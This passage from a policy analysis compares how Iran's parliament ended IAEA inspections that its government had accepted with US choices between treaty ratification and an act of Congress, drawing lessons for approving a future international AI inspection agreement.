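Legislators elsewhere have blocked inspections that their government had already accepted. Iran signed the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which allows short-notice inspections, in December 2003. The government applied the protocol without waiting for parliament, which never ratified it. The government stopped applying it in 2006, after other countries had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and applied it again from 2016 under the nuclear deal.

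In December 2020, days after assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear scientist, conservative deputies passed a law ordering the government to end the extra access it gave international inspectors unless the United States lifted its sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law, but the access ended the following February. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, parliament voted 221 to none to suspend all cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some deputies accused the agency of helping the attackers.

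Iranian deputies answer to unelected clerics as well as voters, and few of them would have taken such a position against the supreme leader's wishes. Still, negotiators of an AI agreement should expect a similar sequence. The executive admitted inspectors on its own authority, the legislature never committed to keeping them, and a hostile event then made them look like spies.

American presidents can also avoid a treaty vote. Setear argues in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* that neither the Constitution, Congress nor the courts dictate whether a president seeks the Senate's consent. For arms agreements, the 1961 law limits the president to a treaty or an act of Congress. Nixon chose an act of Congress for the 1972 agreement limiting missiles, and it passed the Senate 88 to 2 and the House 329 to 7.

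Approving an AI inspection agreement by an act of Congress instead of as a treaty would reduce the votes needed in the Senate from 67 to 60. If the Democrats held 47 seats and a third of Republicans joined them, the agreement would get about 64 votes, enough to pass a law but not to ratify a treaty. The House would also have to approve the agreement, but it must vote on the inspectors' right of entry even if the agreement is a treaty.

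Approval by ordinary majorities is easier to get but may produce a less lasting agreement. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), a study in the American Journal of International Law, found that treaties with the Senate's consent have lasted longer than agreements approved by ordinary majorities. That may be partly because presidents send their most secure agreements to the Senate. The Senate's consent also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. Trump withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate, 31 years after 93 senators had voted for it.
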